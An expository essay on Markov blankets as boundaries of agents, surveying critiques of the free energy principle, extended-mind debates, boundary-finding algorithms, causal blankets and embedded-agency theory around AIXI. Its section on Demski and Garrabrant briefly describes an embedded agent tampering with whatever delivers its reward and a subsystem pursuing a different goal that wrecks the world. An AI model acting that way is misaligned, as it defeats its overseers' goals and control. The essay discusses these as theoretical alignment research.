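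A more critical commentary argued that the theory neglects the difference between observing and intervening. Rats treat a light that comes on by itself as a signal for food, but not a light they have switched on by pressing a lever. To make this distinction, a rat has to treat its own action as coming from outside the system it is learning about. The commentary concluded that the blankets relevant to thinking are the ones in an animal's model of itself and the world, so they would again be part of a model.

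### How often does the independence hold?

The problem so far has been that there are too many Markov blankets, but some more technical critics argue that many systems have none under Friston's original definition.

In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (2020), Biehl, Pollock and Kanai examined Friston's step from influence to probability. They pointed out that his papers sometimes define a Markov blanket by the pattern of influence and sometimes by conditional independence, and that nobody had established how the two are related. In *Laying down a forking path* (2022), Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer interpret the critique as showing that neither condition implies the other.

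The previous section's examples show that Friston's rules about influence neither guarantee the independence a Markov blanket requires nor follow from it. The two houses satisfy the rules but lack the independence, and the three beads have the independence but break the rules.

The equation for the flow shows where the inference fails. Suppose the steady state is Gaussian, with precision matrix K, and each variable has its own independent noise. The direct influence of an external variable on an internal one is then

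influence = −Γ × K(internal, external) + terms containing Q.

Friston's rules require this whole sum to be zero, but independence requires K(internal, external) to be zero. The first condition implies the second only if the terms containing Q, the circulating part of the flow, also add up to zero.

Friston, Da Costa and Parr replied in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* that all the critics' observations were interesting and some were correct, but none undermined the principle. Their reply sets a condition on the circulating terms that closes the gap in the equation above. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai conceded that their criticisms do not apply to work that simply assumes an agent that minimises free energy, so designers of active inference programs can continue as before.

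*How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues, 2021) examines how many systems meet the added condition, using linear systems with weak coupling, which are about the simplest candidates. According to the conclusion that Di Paolo and colleagues quote, the theory's assumptions fail across this broad class, except where agent and environment interact in a fully symmetric way.

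A loop of four variables illustrates why symmetry matters. The external variable drives the sensory one, which drives the internal one, which drives the active one, which drives the external one again. Each variable also drifts back towards zero at rate 1 and receives the same amount of noise. If all four links are equally strong, the terms containing Q cancel, and the external and internal variables are exactly independent given the other two. If the two links that carry sensation have strength 1 and the two that carry action have strength 1/2, the terms no longer cancel, so there is no strict blanket. Most animals are probably unbalanced in this way. A mouse, for example, feels the weather but does almost nothing to change it.

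The unbalanced loop and the two houses both fail the strict test, but the size of the failure also matters, and the test doesn't measure it. In the unbalanced loop, the external and internal variables have a correlation of 0.35, and conditioning on the sensory and active variables leaves only about −0.02. The sensory and active variables are therefore a good blanket for most purposes. The present air temperature is a poor blanket for the two houses, because conditioning on it removes less than half of their correlation.

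Friston's defenders have responded by studying when sparse coupling, in which most pairs of variables do not affect each other directly, produces a blanket. In *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets* (2022), Heins and Da Costa accept that sparse coupling does not guarantee a blanket, and they work out when it produces one for Gaussian steady states. So whether a blanket exists has to be checked in each system. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) checked two standard models, a pair of coupled chaotic systems and a network of on-off units, and found that sparse connections did not guarantee a blanket in either.

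The other response is to treat blankets as a matter of degree. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) answers a critique by Raja and colleagues, who argued that the free energy principle does not cover some interesting systems because it requires a Markov blanket and they have none. The paper accepts the inference but denies that these systems lack a blanket. Its "blanket index" is zero for a strict blanket and grows as a system approaches one in which everything affects everything else. The paper also cites work on weak blankets in systems with very many variables. It argues that in classical physics, being separable from an environment just means having some degree of conditional independence from it.

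This keeps the theory's scope wide but makes it less informative. If everything we can tell apart from its surroundings has a blanket to some degree, we learn little by finding one. Someone also has to decide how low the index must be before a system counts as having a boundary.

Defining a Markov blanket over whole paths avoids the objections about steady states, but it does not make the boundary unique. If five variables form a chain in which each drives only the next, the full history of any of the middle three separates the variables before it from those after it.

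### Does the mind stop at the skull?

Philosophers have used Markov blankets to support opposite answers to the question about the notebook. Jakob Hohwy argued in 2016 that the mind begins where the sensory receptors deliver their input and ends where the brain's predictions about movement are sent out, mainly in the spinal cord. He treated this boundary as a Markov blanket. Everything beyond it, including most of the body, affects the mind only through signals there, so the notebook is part of the environment. Hohwy also drew the sceptical conclusion that a mind could not tell the real world from a demon that produced the same signals.

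Clark, in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket* (2017), agrees that minds have blankets but denies that they have a single, fixed one. A liver cell has a blanket, and so do the liver and the whole person. Which blanket matters can change through learning, tools or growth, as when a caterpillar becomes a butterfly. Clark argues that where the mind ends depends on what we are trying to explain.

Hohwy had three objections to counting a notebook as part of a mind, and Clark answers each of them.

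The first objection is that a notebook does not itself seem to reduce prediction error, which Hohwy takes to be what minds do. Clark replies that a part need not do what the whole does. For example, some birds swallow stones that grind up their food, and these help keep the bird alive even though they are inert. He also imagines aliens whose brains store some memories as fixed images, which they have to look at and interpret to use. We would count those images as part of an alien's memory, he argues, so we shouldn't exclude the notebook merely because it is outside the head.

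Hohwy's next worry is that the system that reduces error must have a clear boundary, and that over the long run this system is most likely to be the ordinary biological organism. A hunter with a gun may deal with a tiger very effectively, but the partnership is brief. Clark compares the notebook to a spider's web, which is outside the spider's body but part of the system that keeps the spider alive. This answer is good for a notebook that someone relies on for years but less convincing for a borrowed phone, and Clark gives no figure for how long a partnership has to last.

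Finally, Hohwy finds it unattractive that the notebook would be both part of the mind and an object that the mind represents. There would be two overlapping agents, one with the notebook and one without. Clark replies that people already live with boundaries like this. Your glasses help determine what evidence reaches you while you wear them, but become an object to look for when you lose them. He would rather identify the person with a continuing process that redraws its boundaries than with any one set of them.

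Clark makes a good case that blankets do not exclude the notebook, but he doesn't show that they include it. One of his own examples suggests that blankets can't settle the question. In 2010 Havas and colleagues used Botox to stiffen people's faces and found that it slowed their reading of emotional sentences. This raises the question of whether a facial expression is part of understanding such a sentence or only an input to it. Clark observes that we could instead ask whether the face lies inside the mind's blanket, but that this rewording brings us no closer to an answer.

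Kirchhoff and Kiverstein are more optimistic. In *How to determine the boundaries of the mind*, they claim that Markov blankets give precise criteria for the mind's boundary without assuming an answer in advance. By these criteria, the boundary is nested and sometimes includes objects in the environment. They are arguing against Hohwy and also against David Chalmers, who helped invent the notebook example but later argued that perception and action are interfaces between a mind and its surroundings. Since Hohwy applies the same formalism and gets a boundary at the sensory receptors, the disagreement must come from something other than the formalism, such as a view about what minds do.

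### A rock has a blanket too

Heat reaches the inside of a rock only through its surface layer. If you knew the full history of the surface's temperature, you would learn nothing more about the inside from the air, so the surface is a Markov blanket over paths. The inside even carries information about the surroundings, since a rock that is still warm at dusk has probably been in the sun. A rock can therefore have a Markov blanket and carry information about its surroundings without doing anything to maintain itself.

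Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer think Friston's account leaves out continual self-production. They defend enaction, an approach on which living things bring about their own identity and concerns through their activity. Enaction draws partly on the theory of autopoiesis, which requires a network of processes to continually regenerate itself and to mark itself off as a distinct unit. Friston described autopoiesis in terms of integrity and persistence, but a crystal growing in a solution has both. The crystal forms once and then stays as it is, whereas a cell has to keep making the molecules it is made of.

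A Markov blanket describes a pattern of independence but doesn't explain what produced it. Friston's equations assume that the blanket exists, and Di Paolo and colleagues note that in these equations nothing needs to regenerate it once the system has reached its steady state.

They also reject the proposal, from Ramstead and others, that a Markov blanket is a statistical version of what enactivists call operational closure. A system is operationally closed if each of its processes depends on at least one other process in the system and helps to sustain at least one other. This definition allows outside influences to reach the inside without passing through any sensory state. Ionising radiation can damage a cell's interior directly, and the cell may survive with its closure intact. In this account, the membrane is one of the processes that make up the cell, like the molecular defences that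 bacteria use against viruses, and it has no special status as the cell's edge.

Their deeper objection is that organisms develop through changes that a fixed steady state rules out. This objection applies less to the path version of the theory. They say they have no proof that the free energy principle could never accommodate enaction, and they don't object to using its methods on particular datasets.

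Friston's category of "strange" particles is meant to separate people from rocks, but it does not require a system to make its own parts, so it could include things we don't usually consider agents. Bruineberg and colleagues cite an example by Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg in which an engine with a centrifugal governor, a spinning device that regulates the engine's speed, can be described as performing active inference. Unlike a rock, the governor regulates something, but it does not build or repair itself.

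Requiring self-production, as the enactivists do, would rule out the rock, the crystal and the governor. It would also rule out the can-collecting robot, which senses, acts and pursues a goal but does not help make its own motors. The requirement is therefore a better test of life than of agency in the broad sense.

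## Can a boundary follow an agent that moves and replaces its parts?

A cell keeps making new molecules and losing old ones, so a list of the molecules inside it soon goes out of date. Similarly, a list of the places an animal occupies is wrong as soon as the animal moves. Most work on Markov blankets has nonetheless tied them to fixed variables. Beck and Ramstead think this has created the false impression that flames and living creatures cannot have a blanket.

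### A grasshopper that may hop either way

In November 2023 Abram Demski published an argument by Sam Eisenstat, another AI safety researcher, that Markov blankets cannot mark the edge of an agent whose movements depend on what it senses. The argument starts from a physical model in which each variable describes the contents of one small region of space during one short period. In this model, a Markov blanket and whatever it encloses are both sets of such regions.

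*Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*, an imagined conversation that summarises Demski's view, illustrates the problem with a grasshopper on a line of meadow patches. Every second, a shadow falls on one side of the grasshopper and it hops one patch the other way. After ten hops it could be in any of eleven patches. If each patch in each second counts as one region, a set certain to contain the grasshopper from start to finish needs 66 regions, because any smaller set would miss it in some possible histories. The grasshopper occupies 11 of these regions, and the other 55 contain air.

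Movement alone doesn't cause this. If the grasshopper always hopped left, a set of 11 regions would contain it exactly. Watching which way the grasshopper goes doesn't help either, because a Markov blanket is a property of the model's probabilities before anyone learns the values of particular variables. Once every value is known, any set of variables would count as a blanket, because there is nothing left to learn.

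In *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, Biehl (2017) had already made much the same point about gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid of the Game of Life, a simple computer simulation. He also imagined two identical aquariums with a different fish in each. Physics would allow either fish to be where the other is, so the regions that a fish occupies differ between possible histories. A fixed set of variables cannot differ in this way, so Biehl concluded that we cannot define agents in general as sets of variables.

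Demski considered getting around this by giving the model a single variable for the grasshopper at each moment, wherever it is. But anyone who can build that model already knows what the grasshopper is, and doesn't need a Markov blanket to find it.

### A blanket that travels with the skin

John Wentworth, also an AI safety researcher, replied that Eisenstat's idea of a blanket was too narrow, because a blanket can be any random variable that makes the inside independent of the outside once its value is known, not just a set of nodes in the original graph. The variable could even be calculated from all the regions together. Demski gave the temperature and lighting at the surface of the skin as examples. "Skin temperature" refers to different regions as the animal moves, but it remains one variable. Demski accepted this and added a note to his post that the argument had needlessly assumed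 that blankets must fit neatly onto a causal model.

Skin temperature alone would not give the grasshopper a Markov blanket. Suppose it remembers which way it last hopped, and both directions were equally likely. Anyone who sees empty air on the right can infer that the grasshopper remembers hopping left, so its memory and its surroundings share 1 bit. If its skin is equally warm in either place, they still share that bit once the temperature is known. The blanket also needs a variable for the grasshopper's position. Wentworth still thought that the boundaries of agents are basically Markov blankets, but he agreed that the simplest version lacks something to do with where the agent is.

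The reply may also have a drawback, which Demski and Eisenstat both noticed. In a causal graph, the arrows distinguish influences on the agent from influences by it. A blanket that need not come from the graph has only conditional independence, which is symmetric, so it can separate the grasshopper from the meadow without indicating which of the blanket's variables are inputs and which are outputs. Demski thought Andrew Critch, whose work had prompted Demski's post, needed that distinction.

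Interventions become ambiguous too. In the physical model, heating one patch of air is a definite act. But a lamp, a warm wind or a fever could all raise the skin temperature, each with different further effects.

Another participant in the discussion suggested recovering causality with a second, high-level causal model. Its variables might be the position of the shadow, the position of the grasshopper and the temperature of the grasshopper's skin. A map would translate every state and intervention in the physical model into one in the high-level model. Changing the physical state and translating the result must give the same answer as translating the change and applying it in the high-level model. Lifting the grasshopper gently to the left and blowing it there with hot air would therefore have to count as different interventions, because only the hot air warms its skin. This is a good test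 of proposed high-level variables, but it doesn't provide a way to find them.

### Parts that change roles

Beck and Ramstead tried to find such variables automatically. Allowing blankets to move creates many more possible blankets, so they looked for the division that gives the simplest description of the whole system.

Their model has three groups of hidden variables, which summarise the environment (s), the boundary (b) and the object (z). It also has detailed measurements of many small elements, such as points along a burning fuse. At each moment every element has one label: environment, boundary or object. For a single object the rules are:

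- The hidden variables follow next (s, b, z) = A × (s, b, z) + constant + noise. The matrix A has zeros wherever the environment would directly affect the object, or the object the environment.
- An element's label can change from one moment to the next with certain probabilities, but it cannot change directly from environment to object or back.
- The measurement at an element depends only on the hidden variables that match its label, plus noise.

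As a flame passes a point on the fuse, that point can change from environment to boundary to object, and then back through boundary to environment. Each of these three labels can also have several versions, called roles. For example, burnt and unburnt fuse both belong to the environment, but they produce very different measurements.

Neither the labels nor the hidden variables are known at the start, so the algorithm estimates them in turn:

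1. It keeps its estimate of the hidden variables fixed and calculates how probable each label is for each element at each moment.
2. It keeps those probabilities fixed and re-estimates how the hidden variables changed over time.
3. It updates its estimates of A and the other parameters, and repeats the process.

The algorithm tries to raise a score that rewards a model for making the data probable and penalises it for unnecessary complexity. This score is the negative of the variational free energy used in active inference, but the model here belongs to whoever is analysing the data, and the flame doesn't need to have one. Beck and Ramstead ran the algorithm at least ten times on each of four simulated systems and reported the run with the best score. They also described other solutions that it found. In three of the systems it looked for one object:

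| System | Object | Boundary | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newton's cradle, most common solution | moving balls, on either side | balls that briefly speed up in a collision | nearly still balls |
| Newton's cradle, next most common | moving balls on one side | nearly still balls | moving balls on the other side |
| Burning fuse | burning zone | front and back of the burning zone | burnt and unburnt fuse |
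| Lorenz attractor | the point near the left loop | the point between loops | the point near the right loop |

Newton's cradle is a row of hanging balls, here five. When a ball swings in and strikes one end, a ball at the other end swings out. An older method from Friston's work uses the forces between the balls and keeps the blanket fixed. It found one object centred on the middle ball, however many balls were moving. In the new algorithm's most common solution, the object vanishes at one end and reappears at the other, although no ball travels between them. Most of the time, no ball belongs to the boundary.

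The fuse is a better test of whether a boundary can follow something that replaces its parts. Beck and Ramstead simulated 200 flames and recorded the temperature, fuel and oxidiser at 200 points along the fuse and at 800 moments. The object label moved along the fuse with the flame, and when one flame went out, its label disappeared. Some runs instead labelled the burnt stretch behind the flame as the object, but they scored lower.

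The equations of the Lorenz attractor describe a point moving chaotically around two loops. The data contained only this point's position, so the "environment" was the same point at a different time. Beck and Ramstead suggest that the result could describe an object that changes identity as it crosses a boundary. The result also means that the algorithm can report an object, a boundary and an environment when only one thing is present.

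The last system was Particle Lenia, an artificial-life simulation in which particles attract or repel each other depending on distance. A disordered soup formed something like a cell, with a nucleus and a membrane, and the membrane later grew rotating structures that resembled flagella. The algorithm could use up to eleven objects and used five: the disordered soup, a simple membrane, a complex membrane, a loose nucleus and a tight nucleus. Eight particles between the nucleus and the membrane kept changing labels as they moved.

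This is impressive because the algorithm had no definition of a membrane. But it labeled the membrane as a different object once the membrane grew flagella, so it sorted by stage of development as well as by part. It might label a caterpillar and the butterfly it becomes as two objects, when a biologist would want to follow one animal.

The user has to choose what to measure and set the maximum number of objects, the number of hidden variables each can have and the number of roles available. The version Beck and Ramstead tested also assumes that the hidden variables change linearly and that the labels change independently of them. They warn that it is unreliable for prediction, because it treats nonlinear effects as noise and its labels soon become uninformative without new data.

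Simplicity is also only one way to choose among blankets. Possati (2026), in *Design, Cups, and Blankets*, adapts the algorithm to product design, where the simplest surface may not be the most useful. He adds a penalty when the predicted behaviour of a surface misses a target by more than a set tolerance. If the data favour no particular surface, the designer's requirements alone determine which kind the algorithm finds. This is reasonable when designing a cup, but a boundary chosen this way would be poor evidence about where an existing agent ends.

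### Causal blankets

*Causal blankets* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) starts from a different weakness in Friston's original definition. If the blanket's present state makes the inside independent of the outside, the inside cannot share more information with the outside than it shares with the blanket. This rules out some ordinary memories. Suppose a squirrel remembers which of eight equally likely holes contains its acorn. Its memory shares 3 bits with the acorn's position, even while the squirrel is asleep and its present sensations and movements carry no information about where the acorn is.

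Their alternative looks at what the past of each part adds to predictions about the other part. Let x be the agent's history and y the environment's history. Two agent histories, x and x′, go into the same group if

p(next y | x, y) = p(next y | x′, y), for every history y and every next y.

The agent's active state is the group its history belongs to when histories are grouped by their effect on the environment. Grouping the environment's histories by their effect on the agent gives the sensory state. Together, the two states form the causal blanket, the smallest summary that keeps everything in each one's past that helps predict the other's next step.

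A thermostat might usually, but not always, turn its heater on when the room is below 20 degrees. If the room's next temperature depends only on its present temperature and whether the heater is on, the active state has two values, on and off. If the heater's next setting depends only on whether the room is below 20 degrees, the sensory state also has two values. It doesn't distinguish 15 degrees from 16, because that difference doesn't affect the heater's next setting.

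Constructing a causal blanket requires time to advance in discrete steps, but it does not require a steady state or Friston's equations for the flow. The system's next step can depend on its whole past as well as its present. Rosas and colleagues prove that every division of a system into two parts has a causal blanket, and that this blanket is unique apart from the names of its values.

Since every division has one, the existence of a causal blanket is no evidence that somebody has divided the system in the right place. Rosas and colleagues therefore measure how much the blanket leaves out:

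leftover = I(next x; next y | both histories).

The thermostat and its room have no leftover if their random disturbances are independent. When the leftover is zero, the agent's whole history is independent of the environment's whole history given the history of the causal blanket. Two lamps that flash at random but always together have an empty causal blanket, because neither lamp's past helps to predict the other. If each lamp is equally likely to flash or stay dark at every step, the leftover is 1 bit. A large leftover may mean that the two parts behave as one, or only that the measurements were too far apart in time.

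A low leftover doesn't identify agents either. Two rocks on different continents have an empty Markov blanket between them and no leftover, but neither is an agent.

Rosas and colleagues present their framework as a way to find sensory and active states from data, but they demonstrate it with a proof. They take a discrete-time version of Friston's equations and put the internal and active states in one part and the external and sensory states in the other. If every influence the equations allow is present, the causal blanket consists of exactly the sensory and active states.

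Someone still has to divide the system into agent and environment before the method can begin. For the grasshopper, this means deciding which observations belong to it wherever it goes, which was the original problem. The method can then find which of its features are relevant to the meadow. But if something unmeasured affects both agent and environment, the active state may predict the environment without causing anything in it, so the method does not fully restore the causal reading that Wentworth's reply put at risk.

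### Objects without goals

Nothing in these demonstrations is clearly an agent. A flame moves and replaces its parts, but Beck and Ramstead's model doesn't test whether it pursues a goal. Their equations also treat the object and the environment alike. In the fuse simulation, the environment's hidden variables tracked the flame's position better than the object's own variables did.

Beck and Ramstead connect blankets to behaviour. If a blanket divides into sensory and active states, its statistics determine the object's policy, which gives the probability of each action after any series of sensory states. But the same statistics also describe how the environment responds to the object, so the environment has a policy too. Having a policy therefore cannot be enough to make something an agent.

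Biehl's thesis treats finding an entity and showing that it is an agent as separate tasks. In place of a set of variables, he uses a pattern, which is a set of variables together with particular values, so different histories can contain different patterns. A pattern counts as an entity if every part of it makes the rest more probable. His measure of this is

the smallest value of log [p(whole pattern) / product of p(parts)], over all ways to divide the pattern.

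Suppose a grasshopper is equally likely to be in any of 100 patches arranged in a ring, and then hops one patch left or right with equal probability. The pattern "grasshopper in patch 50, then in patch 49" has a probability of 1/200, which is 50 times the 1/10,000 it would have if its two parts were independent. It therefore scores log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits. The pattern "no grasshopper in patch 50, then none in patch 49" also scores slightly above zero, at about 0.007 bits. Biehl requires only a positive score, so this pattern counts as an entity too. He acknowledges that entities need not be agents. His example is a soap bubble, which counts as an entity because half a bubble almost never exists without the other half.

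Biehl and Polani (2017), in *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, also define acting and perceiving. An entity acts if another possible entity could occupy the same place in identical surroundings but differ at the next step. A grasshopper that hops left acts if a grasshopper in a different internal state could have hopped right in exactly the same meadow. They call this an extent action, because it changes which variables the entity occupies. If the grasshopper only changed colour, that would be a value action. An entity's perceptions are the differences in its surroundings that change the probabilities of its possible futures.

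These definitions let the boundary move as part of what the entity does, which a fixed set of variables does not allow. They do not separate agents from everything else, because a random event can also count as an action. For example, a lump of uranium may or may not emit a particle in exactly the same surroundings. Biehl and Polani rely on the choice of entities, or on a test for goals, to exclude such cases, but they did not yet have a formal definition of goal-directedness.

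## What changes when an agent is part of the world it acts on?

Unlike Biehl and Polani, who start with patterns, researchers on embedded agency start with an ideal agent that has an exactly defined goal and stands outside its world. They then ask which parts of the agent's definition still make sense once it is inside that world.

### AIXI

The ideal agent is usually AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. At each step AIXI takes an action, a, and then receives an observation, o, and a reward, r. It doesn't know its environment, so it considers every program that could be producing the observations and rewards in response to its actions. It discards the programs that don't fit what it has seen, gives short programs more weight than long ones, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give the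 rule for step k out of m steps, which in words and symbols is

a(k) = the action that achieves max over a(k), Σ over o(k), r(k), …, max over a(m), Σ over o(m), r(m), of [r(k) + … + r(m)] × Σ over q of 2^(−length of q).

The last sum covers every program q that, when fed the actions a(1) to a(m), outputs exactly the observations and rewards o(1), r(1) to o(m), r(m). Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. Suppose only two programs fit the history so far. In the 10-bit program, pressing a button brings a reward, and in the 12-bit program it brings nothing. The shorter program has four times the weight, so AIXI treats a reward as 80% likely if it presses the button.

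The Cartesian boundary is built into this formula. AIXI takes a maximum over its own actions and an average over everything else. Its actions are inputs to each program q, which never computes them. Nothing that happens in the environment can therefore overwrite AIXI's policy, which is why Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call it a Cartesian dualist in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. AIXI also differs in kind from the environments it considers, which are all programs, because no program can compute its choices. Demski and Garrabrant compare it to someone playing a video game who can hold every possible game in his head and never has to think about himself.

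Even within this picture, AIXI generally doesn't learn to predict the value of actions it doesn't take, though it does for those it takes, according to *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). This problem is worst for actions that an agent can try only once.

### The anvil problem

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, predicted that AIXI would at some point drop an anvil on its own head just to see what happens. *Anvil Problem* traces this to the fact that AIXI does not model itself. In the formula, dropping the anvil can change what q outputs, but it can't remove the maximum over each later action, so AIXI plans as if it will still choose the best actions after the anvil lands.

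AIXI can still expect dropping the anvil to turn out badly. Some programs q give no reward after the anvil falls, and the theory's probabilities also allow for the interaction to stop. But AIXI cannot reach either expectation by reasoning that its choices come from a computer under the anvil. It would have to learn, purely as a pattern in its experience, that nothing good follows a falling anvil, and the most direct test would destroy it.

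According to *The Problem with AIXI*, Hutter suggests having a human watch AIXI and reduce its reward as it starts to lift the anvil. This would probably work for anvils. The objection is that AIXI would remain confident that damage to its body can't corrupt its memories. The human would have to anticipate the dangers, because AIXI couldn't work out why they are dangerous, and punishing it after the anvil has landed would be too late.

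### Four jobs that a clean boundary does

Demski and Garrabrant list four ways an embedded agent differs from AIXI. The embedded agent has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about and improve itself, and is made of the same sort of parts as everything else. They sort the problems that arise without a clean boundary into four overlapping areas: decision theory, embedded world models, robust delegation and subsystem alignment.

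In decision theory, a clean boundary makes the outcome a function of the agent's action, so the agent can compare the results of different actions and take the best. That function becomes unclear if the environment contains a copy of the agent. Two robots that run the same program and have had the same experiences will do the same thing. A robot might think it controls both robots or only one, depending on where it draws the boundary around itself.

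An agent can also influence others without sending anything through an output channel. In one of Demski and Garrabrant's games, Alice draws a high or a low card and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability p that the card is high. Alice loses p² dollars, and Bob does best by being honest. Showing a low card costs Alice nothing. But if Bob knows that she would show a low card, he can infer that a hidden card is high, so she loses a dollar whenever she draws a high card. Her average loss is 50 cents, compared with 25 cents if she always hides her card. When Alice hides a high card, her loss therefore depends on what she would have done with a low one.

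An agent that is part of the world is smaller than the world, so it can't hold a complete model of it. Such a model would have to include the agent, and therefore the model itself. The true environment is then missing from the agent's list of hypotheses, and several guarantees about learning no longer hold. For example, the agent's beliefs may swing back and forth forever. Having the right hypothesis wouldn't be enough either, because an agent could know the exact laws of physics and still be unable to work out most of their consequences. Because the model is part of the world, it can also change what it describes. Demski and Garrabrant imagine mapping the route of an unfinished road when the builders will read the map and build the road somewhere else.

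Robust delegation concerns the agent's future. AIXI's rule for choosing stays the same whatever happens, but an embedded agent can learn, rewrite its program, build a successor or tamper with whatever delivers its reward. From its point of view, its future self is another part of the environment. The agent needs to trust that future self without being able to predict everything it will do, much as a driver plans a route through a new city without planning each turn of the wheel. In existing formal models, an agent that trusts its future self because it trusts the output of its own reasoning is inconsistent, and one that trusts it for no reason can put off a task forever.

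Subsystem alignment concerns what is inside the boundary, where an agent made of parts may contain other agents. The Cartesian picture leaves this out because it treats the agent as a single unit. An agent that wants to save the world might set up a subsystem to make money, and the subsystem might propose plans that make money by wrecking the world. Such a subsystem can also arise by accident, because a search through a large enough set of programs may find one that runs its own search in pursuit of a different goal. Friston's nested blankets also allow for agents within agents, but they don't show whether the inner agents' goals agree with the outer one's.

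### Five dollars or ten

The five-and-ten problem shows what goes wrong in decision theory with almost everything else removed. An agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it only cares about money. The agent is a program, A, that returns 5 or 10. The universe is another program, U, that returns whatever A returns. The agent knows the source code of both, and works as follows:

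1. It spends a long time searching for a proof of a sentence of the form "if A returns 5, then U returns x, and if A returns 10, then U returns y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
2. If it finds a proof of such a sentence with x greater than y, it returns 5.
3. Otherwise it returns 10.

This looks safe, since taking five dollars is never better. But if the search is long enough, the agent always takes the five dollars. The reason is the following sentence, P:

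"If A returns 5, then U returns 5, and if A returns 10, then U returns 0."

Suppose P is provable. The agent eventually finds the proof and returns 5, because 5 is greater than 0. U then returns 5 as well, so the first half of P is true. The second half is also true, because A does not return 10, and in logic an "if" sentence is true whenever its condition is false. So if P is provable, P is true.

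The agent can go through this argument too, by examining its own program. This is where Löb's theorem applies. Writing □P for "P is provable", the theorem is

□(□P → P) → □P.

If you can prove that a proof of P would make P true, you can prove P. The agent can therefore prove P, so it takes the five dollars.

Every step in the proof is valid. But "If A returns 10, then U returns 0" is true only because A doesn't return 10, so it can't be used to predict what would happen if the agent took the ten dollars. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof.

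A clean boundary would have helped with the second half of P. With a boundary, the universe is a function f that takes the action as input, so f(5) is 5 and f(10) is 10 whatever the agent goes on to do. The agent compares the two and takes the ten dollars. In the embedded version, U takes no input because it already contains A, and A returns only one number. Instead of f(10), the agent has only a conditional about an action it never takes. AIXI avoids this problem because every program q accepts any sequence of actions as input.

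Using probabilities instead of proofs doesn't restore the slot. If the agent is certain that it won't take the ten dollars, the expected result of taking them involves

P(U returns 10 | A returns 10) = P(both) / P(A returns 10) = 0/0.

Demski and Garrabrant consider several repairs. The agent could look for the shortest proofs first and accept any proof about what its actions lead to. It would then take the ten dollars, but it could fail again if we replaced U with an equivalent program that was harder to predict, because the spurious proof might then be the shortest. Another repair is to make the agent slightly unsure what it will do, since a cosmic ray might hit its circuits. This removes the division by zero, but the agent would then judge an unusual action by what happens when its hardware is damaged. For example, it might always turn left because it turns right only when malfunctioning.

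A better repair makes the agent occasionally take a random action it can't predict, so that it learns from experience what each action leads to. But an action taken at random can have different results from the same action taken regularly. Suppose someone who can read the agent's source code is interviewing it for a job as a security guard. A single random theft might go unpunished, but the interviewer won't hire an agent that steals as a matter of policy.

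Demski and Garrabrant admit that the example is somewhat contrived, because they chose five dollars as the agent's response to a proof and ten as its default. They are concerned that nobody has a satisfactory formal account of how people easily choose the larger bill. They don't expect future machines to be unable to choose it. The choice looks easy to us because we stand outside the problem and can imagine putting a different agent into it. That requires having already divided the universe into an agent and a world with a hole for it, which they say is "most of the work".

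### Actions as part of the history

One way to bring AIXI into its world is to let the same laws explain its actions and its percepts (its observations together with its rewards). Wyeth and Hutter examine the simplest version of this, which they call joint AIXI. It starts from a weighted mixture, ξ, of programs that generate the whole history of alternating actions and percepts. To predict the next percept, e, after an action, a, it calculates

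ξ(e | history, a) = ξ(history, a, e) / ξ(history, a),

and then plans to maximise its expected reward, as AIXI does.

Unlike AIXI, joint AIXI treats its own actions as evidence about which hypothesis is true. Suppose two hypotheses have equal weight. Under the first, the agent has a 90% chance of pressing the left button, and pressing it gives a reward. Under the second, the agent has a 10% chance of pressing it, and pressing it gives no reward. For a left press, AIXI puts the chance of reward at 50%, because it ignores how likely the press was under each hypothesis. Joint AIXI puts it at 90%, because the press was nine times as likely under the first hypothesis.

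Philosophers call this way of choosing evidential decision theory. The agent takes the action it would be happiest to learn it had taken. Causal decision theory instead counts only what the action causes. The evidential method makes sense if something really connects the agent's choice with the payment, but otherwise it resembles wishful thinking.

Wyeth and Hutter's main negative result uses a very simple environment, in which each action is 0 or 1 and the reward always equals the action. They prove that for some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's mixture assigns to the whole run of correct rewards falls towards zero. With AIXI's mixture, this probability never falls below a fixed positive number, because the rule that the reward equals the action is one of the mixture's hypotheses.

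The positive result is that a small change lets the mixture ξ learn every deterministic, computable environment, whatever the agent does. The probabilities in ξ for the next symbol can add up to less than 1, because the history might end, and the change rescales them to add up to 1. The probability of the correct next percept then approaches 1 as the interaction continues.

The two results together explain the failure in the copying example. Since rescaling solves the problem, the original mixture must come to assign the wrong reward a very low probability compared with the right one. The mixture puts the missing probability on the history ending, so on these sequences joint AIXI would keep predicting that its interaction with the world will stop, although it never does.

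The negative result relies on uncomputable sequences of actions that an adversary might as well have picked. Joint AIXI chooses its own actions and may never produce such a sequence, so Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether it would learn to behave well in ordinary environments. They also think the positive result is unlikely to extend to environments with randomness, though this remains open.

### Agents that predict themselves and each other

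Wyeth and Hutter had to treat the actions as adversarial because joint AIXI does not include its own behaviour among the possibilities it considers. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, look for a set of possibilities that includes the agent.

The original AIXI faces a similar difficulty when it meets another AIXI. It considers only environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, with estimates that may rise but never fall. AIXI's own behaviour can't be computed even in this weak sense, so an environment that contains another AIXI is not one it considers. The theorem that guarantees accurate predictions then no longer applies, because it requires AIXI to give the true environment some prior weight, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth.

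Adding the other agent to the list doesn't solve the problem. If Ann adds Ben's strategy to her list, her beliefs change, and her best strategy may change too. Ben's list may then lack Ann's new strategy, and if he adds it, his own strategy may change. So the list has to contain, from the start, the agents that will use it.

Meulemans and colleagues replace environments with what they call universes. A universe gives probabilities for the agent's actions as well as its percepts, and it may contain other agents. The agent begins with a weighted mixture of universes and updates the weights after each action and percept. The mixture gives it a model of itself, which predicts its next action, and a model of its environment, which predicts the next percept after each possible action.

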